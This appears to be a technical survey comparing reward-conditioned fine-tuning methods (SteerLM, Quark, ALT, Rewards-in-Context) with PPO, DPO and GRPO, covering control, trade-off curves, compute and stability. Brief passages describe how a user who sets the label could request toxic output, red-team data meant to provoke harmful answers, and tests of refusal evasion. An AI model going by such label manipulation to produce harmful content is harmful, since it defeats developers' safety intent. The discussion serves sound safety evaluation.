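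Unlike NVIDIA's SteerLM, this run used no attribute predictor and no large dataset of labelled responses from other sources. The team used the same GPT-3.5 Turbo judgements as for ALT and only rewrote the labels, so that "Harmless and very helpful" became `harmful:0,helpful:2`. The labels carried the same information in both runs. If the notation caused such a large difference between the models, a 2.8-billion-parameter model may get much more from a familiar phrase than from a string of attributes and digits. This one run may also have gone wrong for other reasons. For dialogue, the team had dropped the KL penalty, which they had needed in the toxicity experiment to keep the model from producing gibberish.

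The result is weak evidence about how SteerLM performs at the scale NVIDIA used. The 70-billion-parameter models in *HelpSteer2* were trained on labels in the attribute-and-digit format and wrote fluent answers.

### What a test on current models would need

GPT-2 large, GPT-J and Pythia 2.8B are much weaker than any current assistant, and the harms in these experiments are mostly rude or offensive text. A comparison that could guide a developer now would need conditioning, PPO and DPO models trained from the same recent model with equal tuning effort, and a judge that had no part in training. The test prompts would need to include deliberate attempts to get around a refusal, as well as harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, to measure over-refusal (declining reasonable requests).

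Such a test should also cover a risk that PPO and DPO don't share in the same form. A conditioned model learns to write both good and bad responses, each under its own label, so anyone who can set the label can ask for the bad ones. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for Quark and suggest deleting the reward tokens for the toxic quantiles before releasing a model, which they expect to make toxic output less likely but not impossible. They also found that text became less toxic under every reward token during training, though the worst token still gave the most toxic text. ALT's labels are ordinary words, so there is no special token to delete, and a user who writes the prompt could type "very toxic" where the developer would have put "nontoxic".

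## Does conditioning give more control after training?

One conditioned model can produce several trade-offs that would otherwise need separate PPO or DPO runs. In published tests, its output moves in the direction of the label, but few experiments measured how closely the two match. Models with extensive instruction training also follow many requests for a particular trade-off when the user writes them in the prompt, without reward-conditioned training.

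Conditioning is meant to let users adjust the balance between qualities such as helpfulness and coherence after training, whereas PPO and DPO set it during training. PPO maximizes a single number, such as the weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence that Wang and colleagues used. If a customer cares more about coherence, the developer has to train the model again. DPO learns the balance from preference pairs, in which someone has already decided which response is better. Dong and colleagues made this lack of control a main argument for SteerLM, objecting that RLHF aligns a model with implicit values that users cannot adjust when they run it.

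A fair test of control needs three measurements at every setting:

- Match: a response requested at verbosity 1 should get a 1 from an independent rater.
- Side effects: attributes that the user did not ask to change should stay where they were.
- Quality: the response should still be fluent and answer the question.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measures how far a model's output misses the user's goal and how much it changes text attributes the user wanted left alone. It represents both the goal and the output as vectors, with one dimension per attribute. If a user wants a text two points easier to read with the same formality, and the rewrite is 1.5 points easier but 0.8 points less formal, the miss is 0.5 and the side effect is 0.8. The language models tested on a text-rewriting task caused side effects. Prompt engineering, sampling several answers and keeping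 the best, and reinforcement learning all helped to varying degrees, but side effects remained a problem.

### SteerLM's toxicity and humour settings

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM's control over toxicity with 100 conversations from Anthropic's red-team data, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. They took them all from the category with the most inappropriate responses and used only the opening turns. The 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model answered at four toxicity settings, and the Perspective API scored the answers from 0 to 1.

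| Model and toxicity label | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| SteerLM, 0 | 0.063 |
| SteerLM, 3 | 0.086 |
| SteerLM, 6 | 0.096 |
| SteerLM, 9 | 0.104 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.066 |

The score rises at every step, so the label moves it in the right direction. But the range is only 0.04, and more than half of the rise comes between labels 0 and 3. A response that deserved the top toxicity label would presumably score far above 0.104. In the Quark experiments, a continuation counted as toxic only above 0.5. If Dong and colleagues kept quality and helpfulness at 9, as they did in their main evaluation, they requested a combination of labels that seldom occurs in the training data, which might explain the weak effect. They give no margins of error, and with 100 prompts the small step from 6 to 9 could be noise.

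The humour test used two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one at humour 9 and claimed not to know any at 6 or below. Dong and colleagues suggest that this suits a chatbot with a formal persona, but it also lowers quality, because a serious assistant should still be able to tell a joke on request. When asked for a good way to spend a day, the model listed activities at settings from 0 to 3, added a cheeky remark to the list at 6, and answered with a flirtatious one-liner at 9. If the one-liner replaced the list, the user did not get the suggestions they asked for. Two prompts cannot show how often this happens, and the toxicity test did not measure whether the answers stayed helpful.

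Wang and colleagues designed SteerLM 2.0 to match outputs to labels more closely, but they trained it on only one combination of labels, so its benchmark scores don't measure control. They also used the original SteerLM to generate some of the responses in the HelpSteer2 dataset, with random labels to vary the style. This only requires the output to change with the label, not to match it.

### Two rewards and a Pareto front

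Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, so no single model is best for everyone. Suppose model A scores 1.0 for helpfulness and −0.5 for harmlessness, model B scores 0.5 on both, and model C scores 0.3 and 0.2. B beats C on both rewards, so nobody should choose C, but the choice between A and B depends on what the user values. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model beats on both rewards. As the user changes a steerable model's setting, its two scores trace a curve. A better method's curve lies further out, with a higher score on one reward for the same score on the other.

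*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares a conditioned model with two ways of getting such a curve from PPO. Multi-objective PPO (called MORLHF in the paper) maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards and needs a new training run for every choice of weights. Rewarded soups, which Rame and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs one PPO run per reward, and the developer then averages the parameters of the resulting models. For a user who weights helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3, each averaged parameter is 0.7 times its value in the helpfulness model plus 0.3 times its value in the harmlessness model.

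Rewards-in-Context trains one model:

1. Reward models score every response in the dataset. The developer rescales each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and writes the scores into the prompt, to one decimal place.
2. The model trains on all the responses with the ordinary SFT loss.
3. The model then writes 20,000 new responses. Each request sets all rewards but one to the maximum and gives the remaining one a random value, which aims the samples at the Pareto front.
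4. A filter discards every response that falls at or below the 70th percentile on all rewards. With two independent rewards this would keep about half. The model trains further on what is left, together with original responses that pass the same filter.

Steps 3 and 4 are optional. Yang and colleagues used them in two of their four text experiments. One pass over the fixed dataset already gave a good curve, and the extra rounds moved it outward.

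The Rewards-in-Context paper compares its method with multi-objective PPO and rewarded soups on Llama 2 7B. The dialogue tests paired helpfulness with harmlessness and with humour, and the Reddit summary tests paired faithfulness with each of two preference rewards. Each method's curve shows its trade-off between the two rewards, and each point is the average score over 2,000 test prompts at one preference weighting. The curve for Rewards-in-Context lay outside the other two on all four pairs, meaning it achieved better trade-offs, and the method used about a tenth of the GPU time of multi-objective PPO. Multi-objective PPO consistently beat rewarded soups. With three rewards weighted equally, Rewards-in-Context gave the most balanced result, while PPO trained on a single reward did well on that reward and poorly on the others.

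Yang and colleagues also compared Rewards-in-Context with MODPO, a version of DPO for several objectives that trains a separate model for each preference. Rewards-in-Context did better on both tasks, and MODPO failed to balance the two rewards on the summarization task.

The PPO baselines were at a disadvantage on the summaries because they started from an SFT model that was less faithful to the posts than the base model, and they never fully made up the loss. Rewards-in-Context started from the base model and could use the label to regain faithfulness. This is a real advantage of skipping the SFT stage, but a PPO run from a better starting point might have shared it. Yang and colleagues list one set of PPO settings for all runs, with one pass over the data and a KL penalty of 0.2, so better tuning might also have narrowed the gap.

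The same reward models labelled the training data and scored the test responses, and both the helpfulness and harmlessness models were fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 large. This doesn't obviously favour either method, because PPO optimized the same scores. But the curves show only how highly two small classifiers rated each method's responses, and don't measure human preferences.

### From a preference to a label

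A user of multi-objective PPO chooses weights, such as 0.7 and 0.3. A conditioned model needs target scores instead, so Yang and colleagues had to convert one into the other. The obvious conversion is linear, with a weight of 0 requesting the lowest score and a weight of 1 the highest. They took the lowest and highest scores from 50,000 random draws of a normal distribution, which gives about −4 and +4. They also tried two conversions derived from an optimization problem, one with a parameter $p$ set to 2 and one with $p$ set to infinity. For two rewards, their formulas give these targets:

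| Weights | Linear | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1.7 and 1.7 | 4 and 4 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.6 and −1.6 | 3.4 and −0.8 | 4 and 0.8 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 |

The linear conversion did worse in their tests, possibly because a user who values both rewards equally ends up asking for an average response, as in the first row. The other two conversions gave very similar curves, although one sets both requested scores to 1.7 for this user and the other sets them to 4. The requested scores therefore seem to steer the response more than they specify the scores it will get. Yang and colleagues report that, with a single reward, requested and obtained scores are positively correlated, but this doesn't mean that they match.

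A weight of 0, as in the last row, means that the user doesn't care about harmlessness. PPO with that weight would ignore harmlessness, but the conditioned model is asked for the lowest harmlessness score in the range. All three conversions have this effect, so a developer who adopts the method should set a floor for any reward that matters to safety.

### Later comparisons

Three papers from 2025 use Rewards-in-Context as a baseline, and each reports that its own method does better. *UC-MOA* (2025) finds that Rewards-in-Context performs strongly on four pairs of rewards, but that UC-MOA's trade-off curve lies further out in several regions. UC-MOA, short for utility-conditioned multi-objective alignment, is also a conditioning method. *ParetoHqD* (2025) reports that on one of its two-reward tasks the points for Rewards-in-Context are poorly spread along the curve, so changing the preference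 gave the user few distinct trade-offs. A comparison of average rewards would miss this weakness in control.

*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) reports the largest of the three comparisons, with seven pairs of rewards. Its method combines expert models trained for different objectives, and it beat Rewards-in-Context on five of the seven pairs. Rewards-in-Context was slightly ahead at some weightings of helpfulness against harmlessness, which the paper attributes to the training on new samples. The paper treats multi-objective PPO as the theoretical upper bound that its own method approaches. This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' curves, where Rewards-in-Context outperforms multi-objective PPO. The most likely explanation is that the two groups' PPO baselines differ in strength.

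Rewarded soups has held up less well. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) compared it on helpfulness and harmlessness with multi-objective PPO and a new PPO variant, and both methods' trade-off curves lay entirely outside the one for rewarded soups. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) offers a reason. If the experts differ too much, averaging their parameters can produce a model that is poor at every objective, even if each expert is excellent at its own. Beating rewarded soups is therefore weak evidence for a method. Rewards-in-Context still beats it in the 2025 comparisons, but its lead over well-tuned multi-objective PPO is in doubt.

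### Conditioning inside DPO and reinforcement learning

Conditioning can also be used with training methods other than SFT. In 2024, controllable preference optimization added the label to DPO, directional preference alignment added it to rejection sampling (training on the best of the model's own samples), and conditional language policies added it to reinforcement learning.

The idea is easiest to see with preference pairs. Suppose one response scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 and 1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first response wins by 1.4 to 0.6. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the second wins by 0.85 to −0.1. If the developer writes the weights into the prompt and trains on both verdicts, the same pair appears with opposite winners, and the model can get both right only by using the weights. With $w$ for the weights and $r(x,y)$ for the list of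 reward scores, the ideal result is

$$p^*(y\mid x,w) = \frac{1}{Z(x,w)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,w\cdot r(x,y)\Big)$$

This is the optimum of multi-objective PPO for every choice of weights. Such a hybrid still serves many preferences with one model, and it removes two weaknesses of one-pass conditioning. The developer can use $\beta$ to set how sharply the model favours high rewards, so the limit of $1/P(a\mid x)$ no longer applies. A weight of 0 also correctly means indifference to that reward.

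Training a model to maximize a weighted sum of rewards requires the extra machinery of DPO or reinforcement learning, and the model can miss balanced responses. Take three responses that score (2, 0), (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 2). Neither of the others beats the middle one on both rewards, so a user might reasonably want it. But if the weights sum to 1, its weighted sum is always 0.8, while at least one of the others always reaches 1 or more. The model will therefore never favour the balanced response, however the user sets the weights. *ParetoHqD* attributes the narrow coverage of the methods it compared to this reliance on weighted sums. With a model conditioned on target scores, the user can in principle request (0.8, 0.8) directly, provided that the training data contain such responses.

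### Which label to ask for

Hu and colleagues show one model's answers to the same question at three target scores. Asked how to improve time-management skills, the model listed practical steps at a target of 5. At 0, the average of the training data, it only asked what the user needed to do. At −5, it wrote a garbled request for Python code to solve a differential equation. This output is unrelated to the question, whereas a user might expect a low score to produce a less helpful answer. A low score label stands for whatever made responses score badly in the training data, which can include answering a different question.

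A developer must also find a good target by trial and error, and the best target can change with the training data. When Wang and colleagues moved to *HelpSteer2*, which has longer responses, they had to lower the targets for complexity and verbosity from 4 to 2 because the highest verbosity score now corresponded to much longer responses. A setting a customer tuned for one version of a conditioned model may therefore give different results in the next.

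Requests outside the trained range and requests that separate linked attributes both fail because the model was trained on few or no responses like the one requested. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, a 4 is 3.3 standard deviations above average for complexity and 2.6 for verbosity, but only 0.9 for helpfulness. The targets in *Rewards-in-Context* are more extreme. If the rewards were normally distributed, about one response in 32,000 would exceed +4 standard deviations on a single reward, and about one in a billion would on two independent rewards. The model has to extrapolate, and the results suggest it often does so well when asked for better responses. Separating linked attributes is harder. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in the HelpSteer2 ratings, so if the relation is roughly linear, responses rated 1 for correctness average about 1 for helpfulness, with a standard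 deviation of about 0.4. A request for helpfulness 4 and correctness 1 is then about seven standard deviations from the typical response with that correctness rating. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so it should be much easier to change without side effects.

### Asking in plain words

A user of a DPO- or RL-trained model can also write "keep it short" or "be funny" in the prompt. This requires no labels, predictor or extra training, and it covers any attribute the user can describe.

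Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Steerable by Design*. They further trained an SFT version of Pythia 2.8B on conversations in which the response had to express a given concept. One version received the concept as a plain-language instruction, and the other received a SteerLM-style list of features with a level for each. A language model then scored the responses to 10 instructions for each of 100 concepts on how strongly the concept appeared, whether the response followed the instruction and how fluent it was.

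The plain-language version steered more strongly than the version with SteerLM-style labels. Castillo and colleagues had built a 3-billion-parameter model from the start with a separate input for such features, and it fell between the two. They note that their setup favours the plain-language version. The labels also came from a vocabulary of 844 automatically discovered features, which is harder to learn than five attributes with scores from 0 to 4. But the result agrees with the dialogue experiment in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, where a model of the same size also did better with familiar phrases than with SteerLM-style labels.

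Castillo and colleagues also tried steering by prompting alone, without any training for it, which worked poorly on their own SFT version of Pythia. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, which had far more pretraining and post-training, prompting steered about as strongly as their purpose-built model and gave better responses overall. Training on labels may therefore add a good deal of control to a weak model, but a well-trained model already has much of that control through prompting.

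How much more control conditioning gives depends on the attribute. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) measured prompting on nine models with a combined score from 0 to 100. The models averaged 99.2 when asked to be formal, 98.2 when asked to be serious and 83.9 when asked to be humorous, but only 41.5 when asked to be informal. Two methods that steer by changing the model's internal activations did worse than prompting on humour (61.5 and 75.8). On informality, one did slightly better than prompting (48.1) and the other much worse (15.4). Instruction training may give these models a polite default that is hard to change by prompting. Conditioning might have an advantage on informality, because its training data could include casual responses under their own label.

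The wording of a prompt is also less dependable than a trained label. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) studied how adjectives in the prompt affect the output and found that sensitivities were correlated only among models from the same developer. Models also often responded better to a persona, such as an instruction to act as an expert, than to a direct command to have the quality. A developer who relies on prompts therefore has to test the wording again after switching to another developer's model. With conditioning, the developer chooses the labels and can keep them, but the best values still have to be found again, as the change from 4 to 2 in *HelpSteer2* shows.

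## What does each method cost, and how stable is it?

One-pass conditioning takes little more compute than SFT, and in the clearest published timing it used about a tenth of PPO's compute. DPO takes roughly as little compute as one-pass conditioning, but iterative conditioning can take more than PPO. Training on a fixed dataset, as one-pass conditioning and DPO do, is also easier to get right than training on the model's own samples. Iterative conditioning loses part of this advantage.

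### Where the compute goes

The cost of a run has four parts: labelling, sampling, scoring and gradient steps, in which the training program adjusts the model's parameters.

| | One-pass conditioning | Iterative conditioning | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Ratings, usually with a predictor trained on them | A reward function that can score new text | One preference per pair | Preferences or ratings to train the reward model |
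| Sampling | None | Every round | None | Every step |
| Scoring | One pass of the predictor per response | One pass of the reward model per new response | One pass of the reference model per response | One pass each of the reward model, reference model and critic per response |
| Gradient steps | One model | One model, again in every round | One model, two responses per pair | The model and the critic |
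| Full-size models in use during training | 1 | 1, or 2 with a KL penalty | 2 | 4 |

Sampling takes the most time when a large model writes long responses. The model produces one token per forward pass, so a 351-token response takes 351 sequential passes. Scoring a finished response takes one forward pass, because a model can read all the tokens at once, and a gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass.

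Shen and colleagues timed PPO on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, using 12 machines with eight H100 GPUs each. One step with 128 responses took 53.7 seconds, including 35.8 seconds for sampling and 8.5 for updating the models. On Llama 3.1 405B, with 1,008 GPUs, a step took 165 seconds, including 140 for sampling. The larger model also wrote longer responses, averaging 916 tokens in the first few steps, compared with 351 for the 70B model.

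### Counting the responses in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* gives its settings in enough detail to count the work in each run. The table covers only the alignment stage. It assumes that SteerLM's reward model scored every assistant turn in the dataset, and that PPO used each sample once.

| Run | Responses sampled | Responses scored by the reward model | Responses used in gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
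| DPO on human preferences | 0 | 0 | 101,000 |
| SteerLM, one pass | 0 | 288,000 | 288,000 per pass over the data |
| PPO | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Iterative DPO, added stage | 200,000 | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two iterations | 400,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |

The DPO figure is based on seven epochs over 7,221 pairs. Wang and colleagues trained SteerLM 2.0 for two epochs on each iteration's samples. NVIDIA's guide requires two more log probabilities for each response, which brings the scoring total to about 1.2 million passes.

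SteerLM 2.0 sampled 49 times as many responses as PPO and used 37 times the compute (1,184 node-hours against 32, on eight-GPU nodes). At the sampling speed that Shen and colleagues measured, generating 400,000 responses would take roughly 250 node-hours. If the 1,184 node-hours cover both iterations, most of the compute must have gone to scoring and gradient steps.

PPO's compute use looks low here partly because the run was so short. Tuning also takes compute. If Wang and colleagues ran every combination of their five learning rates and five KL penalties at full length, the search alone would have taken about 800 node-hours, still less than SteerLM 2.0 used.

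All these runs also required human labour, through the preference pairs or the reward model. About 1,000 annotators rated the HelpSteer2 responses, at least three per response, and the team discarded about half of all annotations. DPO could use only 7,221 of the roughly 10,150 training pairs, because it cannot learn from a pair whose two responses have the same helpfulness score. A reward model that predicts scores can still learn from the other 29%, and so can a conditioned model.

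### What the published savings include

Hu and colleagues' figure of 9% for their 8-billion-parameter model comes from 65 GPU-hours for conditioning and 730 for PPO, both on the older A100. Filtering took only 27.5 because it trains on fewer responses. PPO ran on 12 eight-GPU machines, with eight for the model in training, two for the critic and one each for the reward and reference models. Conditioning ran on four machines. Its total includes generating and scoring the data, but Hu and colleagues don't report the GPU-hours for training the reward model, which both methods used. If that training had taken 65 GPU-hours, adding it to both totals would raise conditioning's share from 9% to 16%.

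Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their PPO system was not fully optimized. When they timed it, the only sampling speed-up they used was kernel fusion, which merges small GPU operations into larger ones. They list asynchronous generation among the techniques they left out.

Shen and colleagues later measured how much such engineering matters in NVIDIA's own software. Without the specialized inference engine that generates the responses, a PPO step took 372 seconds instead of 54, or 6.9 times as long. Without asynchronous communication between the models, it took 1.5 times as long. If Hu and colleagues' run had been 6.9 times faster, PPO would have needed about 105 GPU-hours, and conditioning would have used about 62% as much GPU time as PPO. This probably underestimates PPO's GPU time, because Hu and colleagues' system already had part of the speed-up and the two experiments used different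 hardware and model sizes. Still, the 9% figure reflects the software of 2023 as much as the two methods.

The GPU-hours for Rewards-in-Context are harder to interpret. The saving of about 90% over multi-objective PPO that Yang and colleagues report involves no reward-model training, because they used ready-made reward models. *MOSLIM* (2025), which proposes a way to align one model with preferences stated in the prompt, gives nearly the opposite result for 7-billion-parameter models:

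| Method | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 400 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 300 |
| Multi-objective PPO | 196 |
| MOSLIM | 164 |

The counts may disagree because they cover different numbers of preference weightings, and multi-objective PPO needs a new run for each one. Rewarded soups, which uses one PPO run per reward, took about twice the 196 hours listed for multi-objective PPO, so 196 hours is probably the time for a single run. For ten weightings, multi-objective PPO would then take 1,960 hours, while Rewards-in-Context would still take 300, or 15% as long. For one weighting, conditioning takes longer. MOSLIM also serves many preferences with one model, but it trains with a reward model and a critic, and it uses the least compute of the methods in its own paper's table.

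*MetaAligner* (2024) uses a third way of counting. Its total for multi-objective PPO includes training seven reward models and the initial fine-tuning, as well as the PPO runs on two datasets. A developer who already has a reward model and an SFT model would have much less training to do, so a ratio based on that total would overstate what they would save by switching methods.

### The price of a round

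Iterative conditioning needs no critic, but it samples, scores and trains in every round. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* reports timings for ALT with a 6-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries. Eight consumer RTX 3090 GPUs sampled the 196,608 summaries for one round in about ten minutes. Training on a selection of them then took three to four hours on two A100s. Ten rounds come to 60 to 80 A100-hours and about 13 RTX 3090-hours, or 32 to 42 hours from start to finish.

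These figures leave out the time to score the summaries and train the reward model. There are no PPO hours for comparison because the team used a downloaded PPO model. Sampling took a small fraction of the training time when eight GPUs shared the work, although the paper calls data collection the most time-consuming stage. Short summaries from a mid-sized model take much less compute to generate than long answers from a 405-billion-parameter one. Training may have been slower than necessary because the team kept part of the training state in ordinary computer memory to fit the model on two GPUs.

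Scoring can be the larger expense when another company's model judges the responses. ALT's dialogue experiments used 20 samples per prompt instead of 96 to save money, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still had to label 40,960 responses per round, or about 819,000 over 20 rounds.

### Online reinforcement learning has become easier to run

In 2023, developers using PPO had to coordinate four large models, two of which had to both generate output and train. Shen and colleagues grouped the four models into two jobs. One job holds the language model being trained and the reference model. Because these have the same architecture, the job can keep the reference weights in ordinary memory and swap them in when needed. The critic and the reward model share the other job in the same way. The two jobs exchange data asynchronously, and the time the first spent waiting for the critic fell to about a hundredth of a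 second per step. Doubling the number of machines made each step 1.8 times as fast.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group rather than with the critic's estimate. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 5. Their mean is 2.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5, so their weights in the update are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67.

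This leaves three models. If a program can check the answer, as it can for many maths and coding problems, the developer doesn't need the reward model either, only the model in training and the reference model, as with DPO. However, GRPO doesn't reduce the sampling, which took two-thirds of the time in Shen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter runs. In their setup, the critic and the reward model together occupied four of the 12 machines, so dropping the critic would free less than a third of the hardware.

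Large runs still take a lot of compute. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the successor to HelpSteer2, lists three reinforcement learning runs at 180, 200 and 900 node-hours. Each step took about two node-hours, four times as many as in the HelpSteer2 PPO run. The compute table does not give the number of responses per step, so the increase is not evidence that the software became slower.

The same table shows that total compute can depend heavily on the type of reward model. The reward model for the 900-hour run took 24 node-hours to train, less than 3% as much as the run itself. A generative reward model, which writes out its judgement as text, took 2,074 node-hours for the same English data. Training a reward model of that kind could therefore take more compute than the alignment run, whether the model then guides PPO or labels data for conditioning.

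### DPO has the same cost advantage

The main efficiency argument for reward conditioning is that it avoids sampling during training, the critic, and the distributed system that connects them, but DPO also avoids all three.

Reward-conditioned fine-tuning and DPO take nearly the same amount of compute per response. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a gradient step on one response takes about as much as three forward passes. Conditioning adds one forward pass of the predictor to produce the label. DPO adds one forward pass of the reference model, and a developer can store and reuse the result because neither the reference model nor the data change. If the models are equally large, either method takes about $3E+1$ forward passes per response for $E$ passes over the data.

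Reward-conditioned fine-tuning can remove a training stage because it can start from the base model, as Rewards-in-Context does, while DPO normally starts from an SFT model. In HelpSteer2, SFT used about 614,000 examples (1,600 steps of 384), and DPO then trained on 101,000 responses, so skipping the second stage would cut the combined gradient work by only about 14%. SteerLM also needs a trained predictor, which DPO on human preferences does not.

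Conditioning has a small memory advantage over DPO, which keeps a second, reference model loaded unless the developer stores its outputs beforehand. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, can remove this difference because the frozen model can serve as DPO's reference. For SteerLM on Llama 2 70B, Shen and colleagues found that LoRA cut the minimum number of GPUs from 32 to eight and made training five times as fast per GPU. The MT-Bench score went from 7.54 to 7.43, a difference they consider noise.

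DPO is also fairly easy to reproduce. Shen and colleagues followed the published recipe for Zephyr, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, in their own software. DPO raised their model's MT-Bench score from 6.77 to 7.60, while the original went from 6.64 to 7.34. So the choice between conditioning and DPO has to depend on something other than compute, such as quality or whether adjustable labels are wanted.

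### Settings that needed tuning

Developers have more settings to tune for PPO, but none of these methods works without a search.

| Run | What the developers searched or had to adjust |
|---|---|
| PPO, Wang and colleagues | Five learning rates ($1\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-7}$), five KL penalties (0.001 to 0.005), 16 checkpoints |
| DPO, Wang and colleagues | Four learning rates ($9\times10^{-8}$ to $3\times10^{-7}$), two KL penalties (0.0004 and 0.001), a checkpoint every 25 steps |
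| SteerLM 2.0, Wang and colleagues | Target values for complexity and verbosity |
| Conditioning, Hu and colleagues | Target score |
| Quark | Number of quantiles, KL penalty, frequency of sampling |
| ALT | KL penalty, ranking within each prompt or across all prompts, samples per prompt |

One-pass conditioning has the fewest settings to tune, and its main one, the target label, is the easiest to adjust. A developer can try another label on the finished model without training again, whereas changing the KL penalty requires a new run. The table may make conditioning look easier to tune than it is, though, since researchers don't always report what they tried.

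The right PPO settings also vary widely between projects. The KL penalty was 0.003 in HelpSteer2, 0.01 in Hu and colleagues' run and 0.2 in the Rewards-in-Context baselines. Part of that range reflects different reward scales, but a developer still cannot simply copy a value from another paper. Even within one project, the best settings can depend on the reward model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the best runs used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$ for 430 steps with the English reward model and $5\times10^{-7}$ for 90 steps with the multilingual one.

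There is less evidence that PPO collapses than its reputation suggests. Hu and colleagues warn that an unsuitable random seed, KL penalty, learning rate or batch size, among other settings, can make the policy collapse. But the studies they cite are about reinforcement learning in general, including simulated control and cooperating agents, and predate its wide use on chat models. Their own PPO run converged and matched reward conditioning. The PPO model in HelpSteer2 lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, which is a much milder problem than collapse.

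### Why repeated rounds are less stable

With a fixed dataset, the correct answer for each training example never changes. The loss is an average over known text, so a developer can compute it on held-out examples and stop training when it rises. A bad update makes the model worse but doesn't change the data, so the next batch moves the model back toward the correct answers.

In online training, the model trains on responses it generates. If an update makes its responses repetitive, the next batch will be repetitive too, and the reward model will have to score text unlike its training data. If it scores that text highly, the next update makes the problem worse. The training reward can rise throughout, so the developer has to read samples or run a separate evaluation to notice the problem.

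Iterative conditioning falls between the two. Each round is as easy to run as other supervised training, but its data come from the model the previous round produced. The limit on how far one round can move the model also compounds. With five quantiles, if each round trained only on fresh samples, the limit after ten rounds would be a factor of $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million.

ALT needed a KL penalty in the toxicity experiment, where the model could otherwise get a low toxicity score by writing gibberish. In the summary and dialogue experiments, removing the penalty did not raise ALT's perplexity much. The difference seems to come from the starting point, since those experiments began from SFT models with a clearly defined task, whereas the toxicity run began from a pretrained model that had only a few words to continue.

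Starting from an SFT model is not always enough to keep training stable. In the dialogue experiment, the SteerLM-style baseline also trained without a KL penalty, and its perplexity rose far above the SFT model's, while ALT's stayed close to it. High perplexity doesn't prove that text is bad. The dataset's preferred responses scored about 190 because they came from a different source and the SFT model assigned them low probability. But the baseline's nonsensical answer to the shampoo question confirms the problem. This run is little evidence about one-pass SteerLM, which never trains on its own output.

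One-pass conditioning is more stable than DPO in one respect. Its loss has a minimum, so extra training mostly risks ordinary overfitting. The DPO loss has no minimum when each pair has a single preference label, so a developer must decide when to stop. Wang and colleagues chose a stopping point by testing a checkpoint every 25 steps over a run of about 395. This takes some evaluation time, but far less than running an online system with a critic and a reward model.

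## Does the gain come from conditioning or from fresh samples?

With the same loss, training on fresh samples (responses drawn from the current model) usually beats training on a fixed dataset. Part of the gain comes from the reward model that scores the samples. The choice of loss also matters, most clearly in code generation. Nearly all of this evidence is about DPO and similar methods, so it is only indirect evidence about conditioning.

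### Two choices in one comparison

Moving from one-pass conditioning to PPO changes both the loss and the source of the training responses, so a better score could come from either change. The table sorts the methods by loss and by response source. "Policy gradient" is the family of reinforcement learning updates that includes PPO and GRPO.

| Loss | Fixed responses | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
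| Conditioning | SteerLM, Hu and colleagues' conditioned model, the baseline in the KTO experiment, Chain of Hindsight | Quark, ALT, Rewards-in-Context with its extra rounds |
| Filtered SFT | Hu and colleagues' filtered model | Rejection sampling |
| DPO | DPO in its original form | Iterative DPO |
| Policy gradient | The PPO variant in the KTO experiment | PPO, GRPO |

SteerLM 2.0 belongs in the right-hand column, between conditioning and policy gradient, because it samples from a conditioned model and its update can also lower a response's probability.

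Methods exist for every combination of loss and response source, but individual studies leave most combinations untested. The KTO experiment compares losses only on fixed responses, and the Quark experiment compares them only on fresh samples. Hu and colleagues compare one-pass conditioning with PPO, so both the loss and the response source differ. *HelpSteer2* tests the most combinations, but its SteerLM and DPO models learned from different datasets, and its iterative DPO trained on far more samples than PPO. None of these studies compared conditioning with DPO on both fixed and fresh responses, using the same responses and reward model for each method.

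Among reward-conditioned methods, Rewards-in-Context comes closest to testing whether the gain comes from conditioning or from fresh samples. Its trade-off curve moved outward after extra rounds on new samples, but those rounds also added a filter and more training. Earlier, Wang and colleagues found only minimal gains from SteerLM's optional sampling step.

### DPO and responses missing from its data

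Xu and colleagues proved that DPO can favour responses missing from its data. To test whether this happens in actual training, they built a toy task with eight prompts and eight possible responses, and let the preference data cover only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept uncovered responses rare because its KL penalty applies to whatever the model samples.

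They then trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of safety and helpfulness for each pair of responses. The starting model had been trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so its own responses differed from those in the pairs. Helpfulness is scored relative to Beaver, a model released with SafeRLHF.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
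| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
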